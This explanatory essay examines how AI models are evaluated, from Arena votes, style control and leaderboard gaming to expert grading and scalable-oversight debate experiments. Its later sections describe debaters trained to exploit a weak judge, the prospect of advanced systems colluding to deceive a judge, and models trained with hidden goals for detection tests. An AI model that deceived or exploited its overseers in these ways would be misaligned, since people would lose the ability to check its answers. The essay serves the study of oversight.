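On Arena, the user's opinion decides which answer wins, whereas in chess the rules decide who wins. Even if a rating predicts Arena votes accurately, that doesn't show that the better answer won. Tang and colleagues, for example, tested chatbot ratings against other votes, not against correct answers.

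An invented example shows how far votes and accuracy can differ. Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of factual questions correctly and model B answers 80 per cent, but B writes more attractively. Users notice only a quarter of the wrong answers. If they notice an error in just one of the two answers, they vote for the other. Otherwise they choose B 55 per cent of the time because of its style.

A then wins about 47 per cent of the votes, and B is rated about 24 points higher, although B makes twice as many mistakes. The ratings predict future votes perfectly but put A and B in the wrong order, and collecting more votes only narrows the error bars. If the users noticed every error, A would win 51 per cent of the votes and be rated about 9 points higher than B.

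For some prompts, the user's opinion is close to being the ground truth. Someone who asks for a birthday poem can usually tell which of two poems is better. LMArena describes human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex". Users have more trouble judging answers when the prompt has a right answer they don't know, which is often why they asked.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one example, the winning answer invented something that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, and its figure is hard to take at face value, because two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree only half the time. Arena's votes cannot be random, since they put chatbots from early 2023, such as Dolly 2.0, near the very bottom of the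 list and the newest models at the top. Like the lay judges in other fields, voters can evidently recognise large differences in quality. The examples of wrong answers winning are more relevant to the top of the list, where a preference of 51 per cent decides the order.

### Correcting for style

Voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers even when they are no more accurate, according to the chatbot vendor Botnation. Surge AI says Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for the leaderboard. When a user asked this version for the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer the question.

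Arena tries to remove such effects with a method called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. With one measure of style, such as length, the gap that determines the predicted vote becomes:

(*R*_A − *R*_B) + β(*x*_A − *x*_B)

Here *R*_A and *R*_B are the models' ratings, and *x*_A and *x*_B are the lengths of their answers. The program estimates β, the value of extra length in rating points, together with the ratings. If users choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time, the extra length is worth about 35 points, and the program attributes those points to length instead of adding them to the wordier model's rating.

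The same method can correct for where an answer appears. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each effect before including the votes.

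But the program can correct only for features that someone has measured. If a confident or flattering tone wins votes, a term for length won't remove that advantage. The correction can also go too far, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. The right adjustment may also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently for web searches than for ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for searches while it studied the difference.

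### Testing many versions and publishing one

Companies can also improve their ratings by choosing which model to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions under code names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. A company could see the scores and release only the version that did best.

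Part of the best version's lead is luck. To measure this, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the error bars overlapped. With margins of about 20 points on each score, a gap of 17 or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this chance variation when it publishes only the higher score.

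The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raises the score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

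LMArena's figure is about right if the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes, luck typically moves a rating by about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions will on average be about 2.25 times that far above its true level, which is about 14 points, or somewhat less once ties are included.

If the versions really differ, the gain can be much larger, and it lasts. If their true appeal to voters typically varies by 20 points around the average, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average and will keep its lead as new votes come in. LMArena argues that any large gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true if voters prefer better answers. If they prefer longer or more flattering ones, the company has used the votes to find the version that pleases voters most.

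Training on Arena's data could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all battle data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues put the normal correlation between Arena and ArenaHard scores at 98.6 per cent, but this might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena's prompts.

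Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. Arena earns money from companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

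Arena still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model. Since September 2025, it has marked a score based on votes from before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for a version that scored well by luck, but not for one chosen because it appeals to voters. Arena now also keeps a public list of models it has withdrawn from battles, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, most of them without announcement.

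### How two votes can change the winner

Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. Testing every combination of votes would have taken far too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential ones. They then removed those votes and fitted the ratings again to confirm the result.

Upsets are likely to be the votes that affect a ranking most, because a leading model's rating falls far more when it loses to a very weak model than when it loses to its nearest rival. If the top two models are almost level, removing one or two upsets can reverse their order.

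This is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The finding mostly confirms that first place among nearly equal systems means little, as overlapping error bars already indicate. Deliberate manipulation is a more serious risk. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred fake votes can change the top rankings. Arena removes votes from users whose voting patterns look abnormal, but a manipulator who votes honestly most of the time would be harder to detect.

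The rankings were much more stable on MT-bench, a smaller test. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench uses carefully written prompts and expert judges. They did not find that rankings based on AI judges' votes were consistently more or less fragile than those based on people's votes.

### Grading by professionals

Arena has offered a separate ranking for expert-level prompts since November 2025. These make up about 5.5 per cent of all prompts, and Arena selects them by how specific they are and how much reasoning they require. But a difficult prompt doesn't guarantee an expert voter, because a student may have copied it from an exam.

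OpenAI's GDPval, a test introduced in 2025, uses selected judges instead. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations set tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal document, and supply a finished example. Other professionals in the same occupation compare that example with an AI model's version without knowing which is which, and say which is better or whether they are about as good. Hiding the source prevents open prejudice for or against AI, although a grader may still recognise a model's writing style.

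The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to paid freelance projects. It measures how often people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

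On 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 had an Arena text rating of 1,507 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502, even though Fable had successfully completed about twice as many freelance projects. The voters may still have judged the answers they saw correctly, since everyday chat and long projects require different abilities, and the two tests may have used different settings. But someone choosing a model for a long project would learn almost nothing from the five-point gap.

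A score on the Remote Labor Index compares each model with a human professional, so unlike an Arena rating, it has a meaning outside the group of models. The comparison also gives the score a ceiling, because two models that match or beat the professional on nearly every project will score almost the same even if one is much better. Graders would then have to compare the models' work directly, and might struggle if both models were well above the graders' own level.

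In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that draws on both votes and users' actions, such as whether they download the finished file or have to ask again. Downloading a file suggests that the user found it useful, but not that its contents are correct.

### Turning experts' standards into an AI grader

Professionals are too slow and expensive to grade millions of answers, so developers often use AI models as graders. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (October 2026) described how their company, Forum AI, tries to make such a grader judge as experts would. They first applied their approach to AI answers about the news.

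Senior experts first assess the same answers and explain their reasoning. The company's staff turn the explanations into written standards, such as how to classify a source or when an answer counts as politically neutral. Other experts apply the standards to a set of examples, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Engineers then adjust the AI grader until its verdicts match the experts' as closely as possible, and test it on examples they held back.

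Two experts using the standards agreed well on the type of source, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67, on whether an answer leaned left or right.

The researchers also gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a short description of the source-grading task and asked them to devise their own standards. The table compares the two agents with the grader that had the experts' standards.

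| Measure | With experts' standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' ranking of sources | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Agreement on which sources are bad (0 is chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with experts' ranking of whole answers | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in a whole answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The experts' standards clearly helped, but the comparison favours them. The unaided agents had to guess that the experts counted commercial pages and informal sources as bad, saw no graded examples, and could revise their work only once. The results therefore show that the agents could not guess the experts' rules, but not that they judged sources badly. Even with the rules, the grader's correlation with the experts on whole answers was only 0.37.

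Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as truth, and that a different panel might set different standards. An automated grader can repeat a panel's judgement millions of times, but it also repeats any mistake the panel made, and it doesn't help with work the panel could not judge.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A patient's symptoms could come from the heart, the lungs or the nerves, and a cardiologist may be able to say only that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than the people or models checking them.

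Suppose each question has *K* possible answers and a different specialist is responsible for each one. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether theirs is the right answer. If the specialist says yes, the organiser has an ordinary answer key for that question, and otherwise has ruled out one wrong answer.

An AI system that gives the right answer never picks the one that the specialist ruled out. A system that gives a wrong answer picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, its accuracy is therefore:

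(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If a system avoids the ruled-out answer on 90 per cent of four-option questions, an evaluator can calculate that it is right on 70 per cent of them (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7) without knowing which ones.

But each partial answer carries less information than a full one. To match the precision of an ordinary key, the organiser needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is about four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many for a system that is right 20 per cent of the time with 16 options.

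Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, the partial answers gave an average estimate of 92.7 per cent, the same as the full answer key. On mathematics questions, they gave 48.4 per cent, compared with 44.2 from the key, and the estimates typically varied by about 11 points between runs. Combining partial answers with some ordinary ones brought the mathematics estimate to 44.9 per cent. The researchers also used the method to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents outperformed several that people had designed.

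The researchers generated the partial answers in these tests from answer keys instead of asking specialists, so every ruled-out option really was wrong. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 5 per cent of the ruled-out answers in the four-option example were actually right, the estimate would fall from 70 to 61 per cent. Random mistakes like these would affect all systems similarly, so the ranking would usually stay the same even though the estimates would be wrong. The method also needs specialists whose fields together cover a fixed list of options, so it doesn't fit a patient with two diseases or a disease nobody has described.

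### When the questions are the opponents

AI models can be rated without human votes when the right answers are already known. Item response theory, an exam-design method that researchers also use for forecasters, can rate models on the scale used for chess ratings by treating each question as an opponent.

This makes it possible to compare models that have taken different tests. A model that gets 60 per cent on a hard test may deserve a higher rating than one that gets 80 per cent on an easy test, and the method can account for the difference in difficulty if enough other models have taken both. The ratings don't depend on whether anyone liked the answers, but they measure only what the questions cover, so a model could be rated very highly and still write a confusing letter.

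Questions measure a model's rating less precisely when they are too easy for it. If a model has an even chance on each of 500 questions, the typical error in its rating is about 16 points. If it has a 99 per cent chance on each, the error is about 78 points, because the estimate depends almost entirely on about five mistakes. A model that answers every question correctly has no finite best estimate of its rating, and neither does a chess player who has won every game.

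The answer key can also become the weakest part of the test. Suppose the key has 10 mistakes in 500 questions. A perfect model scores 490, but a model that repeats all 10 mistakes and gets 482 of the other 490 questions right scores 492. The test-writers can look for such errors by rechecking questions that strong models miss more often than weak ones do. But the strong models may instead share a mistaken belief, so someone still has to work out whether the key or the models are right.

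Test-writers can set problems they can't solve themselves if the answers are easy to check, as with factoring a large number or proving a theorem in Lean. They can also ask about future events and wait for the outcome. Chess engines passed the best human players long ago, but people can still rate them because the engines play each other and the rules determine who won. There are no such rules for judging a legal opinion better than any lawyer could write, and a panel of lawyers might mark its best argument as a mistake.

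## Can a weaker judge tell which of two stronger advisers is right?

A lawyer who can't find the flaw in an expert legal opinion may still recognise it once a rival expert points it out. In 2018, the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a form of scalable oversight based on this hope. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Each debater tries to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

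Sometimes a criticism is easy to check. If one adviser says 8,633 is prime, a rival can reply that it is 89 times 97, and the judge only has to multiply. If the first adviser had named 8,641, which is prime, a dishonest rival would have had to invent a factor, and the judge could have exposed the lie with one division.

Few disputes can be settled by arithmetic, so debate needs a more general premise: a true criticism must be easier to defend than a false one. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose each of two advisers criticises the other's answer, and only one of them is right. The judge accepts a true criticism with probability *t* and a false one with probability *f*. If the judge accepts just one of the two criticisms, he or she sides with the adviser who made it, and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance of siding with the right adviser is then:

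½ + (*t* − *f*)/2

If true and false criticisms are equally common, a judge who accepts 70 per cent of the true ones and 50 per cent of the false ones will be right 60 per cent of the time. If both kinds are equally convincing, the judge will do no better than chance, however able the advisers are. If false criticisms are more convincing, the judge will do worse than by tossing a coin.

### Two games of Deception Chess

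Chess is convenient for testing the premise because a player can receive advice from someone much stronger, and the result of the game shows whether it helped. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed training two kinds of chess program, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which kind was giving the advice. In one version, the two programs would debate their suggestions in front of the player.

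A deceptive program would have to suggest moves that look good but fail several moves later. The friendly program would also have trouble winning the player's trust, because the best moves can look strange to people and the deceptive program can copy anything the friendly one says.

A small group tried something similar with human advisers in 2023. In each of their Deception Chess games, a player with three advisers faced a stronger opponent. The advisers were better at chess than both of them. One adviser wanted the player to win and the other two wanted the player to lose. They discussed the moves with the player in an online chat, and the player didn't know who was honest.

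In the first game, the ratings were very roughly 850 for the player, 1250 for the opponent, a computer program, and 1550 for the advisers. Without help, the player's expected score would have been about 0.09. The player won, but had not worked out whom to trust. After one deceiver confessed, the player still thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the other deceiver was the honest adviser.

The deceivers mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust, and one of them accidentally talked the player out of a mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. Later, the honest adviser suggested a strong pawn move that gave up material, and the player rejected it as suspicious. By then, the opponent had made so many errors that the player won easily anyway.

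The second player was new to chess and had advisers rated about 1900 on the website Chess.com. The honest adviser insisted that capturing a rook would be a horrible blunder, but the player, short of time, followed a deceiver's advice to capture it and lost the queen on the next move. The player lost the game but said afterwards that this deceiver had clearly been lying. After learning that there was a second deceiver, the player identified that one too, with 90 per cent confidence. Evidently, a player who can recognise a dishonest adviser can still lose by failing to recognise a bad move in time.

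The wider gap in skill seems to have made the honest adviser's job harder. The beginner couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers argued from general principles, which a deceiver can cite as easily as an honest adviser can.

The organiser ran only these two games. One win in two is compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 99 per cent, and the players, advisers and opponents all differed between the games. The second player was also confused about chess notation and made some moves by mistake.

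### What to compare debate with

Experiments with AI advisers have been much larger, but their results depend on what the researchers compare debate with. In the best-known early studies, by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, debaters argued over a question about a story that they could read but the judge couldn't. The studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

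That condition makes it easy for debate to outperform consultancy. Suppose an AI model answers 75 per cent of two-option questions correctly. If researchers assign it the wrong answer to defend half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right only 50 per cent of the time. In open consultancy, the model defends whichever answer it thinks is right, so the same judge will be right 75 per cent of the time. A debate that leaves judges 70 per cent accurate would do much better than the first kind of consultancy but worse than the second.

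*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage weakened when judges could read the passage themselves, so some of the benefit may have come from debaters finding useful quotations rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains from debate when they tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic.

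Bowman and colleagues used a simpler method in 2022. People who chatted with an AI model before answering difficult questions did better than the model alone or people without it. This seemed to show that people could get correct answers from a model that was often wrong.

### When people should have copied the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether such gains would persist when people knew little about the subject. In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually right but not always. When asked directly, it had been right on three of each person's four questions.

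Participants got 55 per cent of the questions right before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have got 75 per cent right by copying the model's direct answers.

Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. They finished at 73 per cent and the others at 69 per cent, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not statistically significant. Reading the arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

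Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Another 40 participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to test an adviser who makes careless mistakes, but it wouldn't expose one who lied consistently.

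In the second study, people had more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
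|---|---|---|
| AI answer and suggested research questions | 53 (approximately) | 73% |
| AI answer only | 53 (approximately) | 74% |
| No AI help | 10 | 73% |

The suggestions didn't help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40 per cent of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The ten people who worked without AI did about as well as everyone else. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, though two others were among the worst. The researchers recruited this small group separately, so its results can't show that people do better without AI.

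After doing their own research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has read a plausible explanation may look up one of its claims, find it true, and trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is elsewhere. Offering a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

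These results made the earlier success puzzling, so the researchers reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data. On the general-knowledge questions, people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who had asked it once or not at all. This may be partly because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and deferring to the model when you don't.

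A person who answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest can do better than either would alone, even if they can't judge the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 60 per cent alone. The model is right on 75 per cent of all questions, including 75 per cent of those the person knows. Together they get 20 per cent from the person's knowledge and 60 per cent from the model (three-quarters of the remaining 80), for a total of 80 per cent. If a newer model correctly answers every question the person knows, the pair can do no better than the model alone.

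This explanation may account for some of the gain on general knowledge, but not for the gain that Bowman and colleagues also found in reading comprehension. People may have brought other skills to that task. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help, so a full debate might still do better.

### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Elasky and colleagues avoided the weak form of consultancy by letting the AI models say what they believed. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The researchers compared three conditions:

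- The judge sees only the solution.
- The judge also reads the proposer's defence of it.
- The judge reads the proposer's defence and a critic's response, which may agree or disagree.

Each problem had a known answer, so the researchers could check every verdict. They scored the judges by giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70 per cent of the solutions were right, a judge who approved them all would be 70 per cent accurate but would score only about 41 out of 100 on this measure.

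The table shows how much the critic improved the score compared with the proposer's defence alone, and how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Improvement from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
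| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two. With simpler instructions to the judge, the improvement in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so its size depends on how the instructions are worded. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A defence by the proposer had made them more willing to approve both right and wrong solutions.

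Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less after receiving a critique. Because both conditions failed together, the five pairings can't show which mattered more.

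The judges' scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, and left only a single criticism. The method can therefore be run with less work, but the experiment provides little evidence that arguing back and forth brings out the truth.

In the pairings that benefited, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. Copying is reasonable when the critic is sincere, as these critics were, since nobody had asked them to mislead. It would be disastrous with a dishonest critic like the deceivers in the chess games. The study also covers only code and logic puzzles, where a judge can test a claimed error against an example.

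### Human judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on questions that people can't test so easily. It reports experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

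Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The researchers assigned the consultant to the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

The rise after debate, from 41 to 57.6 per cent correct, is statistically significant, but it started from below chance. People who lost confidence in their first answer and guessed would also have risen, to about 50 per cent. The final score is therefore better compared with 50 per cent, and it is only modestly higher. Other participants who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject got 58.4 per cent right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

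Combining several people's answers helped more. When the researchers counted the votes of small groups and gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among group members after the debate added nothing.

Reading the debates had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. When GPT-5.2 was not told to hold a particular belief, its accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

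Carro and colleagues also found reason to doubt that truth has a natural advantage in argument. They gave seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs about a subject, showed them a debate and then let them discuss it. Outnumbered copies abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different AI models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so truth had the advantage.

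The false arguments may have been more persuasive in the first case, or the copies with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly. This was also a discussion among judges rather than a contest between two debaters, so pressure from the majority matters too. Training may be a bigger threat to the premise. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which practice with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

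### Measuring the judge's disadvantage in Elo points

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to study how far debaters can outmatch a judge before debate stops working. They had AI models of different ability take turns as debaters and judges. Each model received one rating as a judge and another as a debater, and a wrong verdict counted as a win for the debaters. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between the judge's rating and the debaters' rating into the chance of a correct verdict.

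The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. On questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher Arena scores were better judges, but they were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer. The second result makes sense because the same model argued both sides, so any extra persuasive skill helped the true side as much as the false one.

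Suppose a model's judging rating rises by half a point for each point of general rating, while its debating rating stays the same. A judge whose judging rating equals the debaters' debating rating will be right half the time. Replacing this judge with a model 200 general points stronger adds 100 points to the judging rating, which raises accuracy to 64 per cent. Making the debaters 200 general points stronger doesn't affect accuracy. A gap in general ability therefore doesn't by itself show how badly a judge is outmatched at judging debates.

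The real ratings came from only 20 questions in each of four sets, and in one set stronger judges did little better than weaker ones. Recchia and colleagues make the more basic objection that the questions didn't get harder as the models improved, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. In that case, the rising line measures the judges' knowledge and is little evidence that they can follow a debate beyond it. The general ratings are imperfect too, since they come from users' votes.

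Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of judges would work. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still, until the chain reached a model far stronger than the first. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time succeed together only about 51 per cent of the time.

For debate, they estimated that the best chain across a gap of 400 general points would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50 per cent of the time, so that is a more suitable baseline than the expected score of 0.09 for a chess player 400 points weaker than the opponent. The estimate assumes that the lines fitted to past results continue and that the two debaters really oppose each other, though advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

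### Questions that stay matters of judgement

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could tell whether a method worked. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. The companies would need them most for questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release.

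A weaker judge can try dividing a hard question into easier ones, as a teacher might check a long calculation line by line. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that some parts will remain matters of judgement however finely people divide the question. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goal. They train a smaller model to have a hidden goal and test whether their methods detect it. A judge can check that the code ran properly and the numbers are correct. But someone still has to decide how much the result reveals about the new system, and experts may disagree.

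Bowkis and colleagues also give the best reply to their own argument when they say that dividing a question can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if none of the parts is certain. They regard it as an open question how often this is true of AI safety research.

Small errors in judgment can add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten parts, and a judge is right about each one 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge will be right about all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Debate can avoid this problem because the critic can choose the weakest part, and the judge needs to rule on only that one. The judge is then right 90 per cent of the time, provided the critic has found the part that is wrong.

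This works for a chain of reasoning that one bad step can break, but less well when a conclusion rests on many studies that each provide some support. If ten independent studies each double the odds that a system is safe, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may be worth no more than one study, like Goldman's hundred disciples who repeat a single expert's view. Each study could be correct on its own terms, so a judge who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A critic could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would again have to use judgement to decide how much it weakens the evidence.
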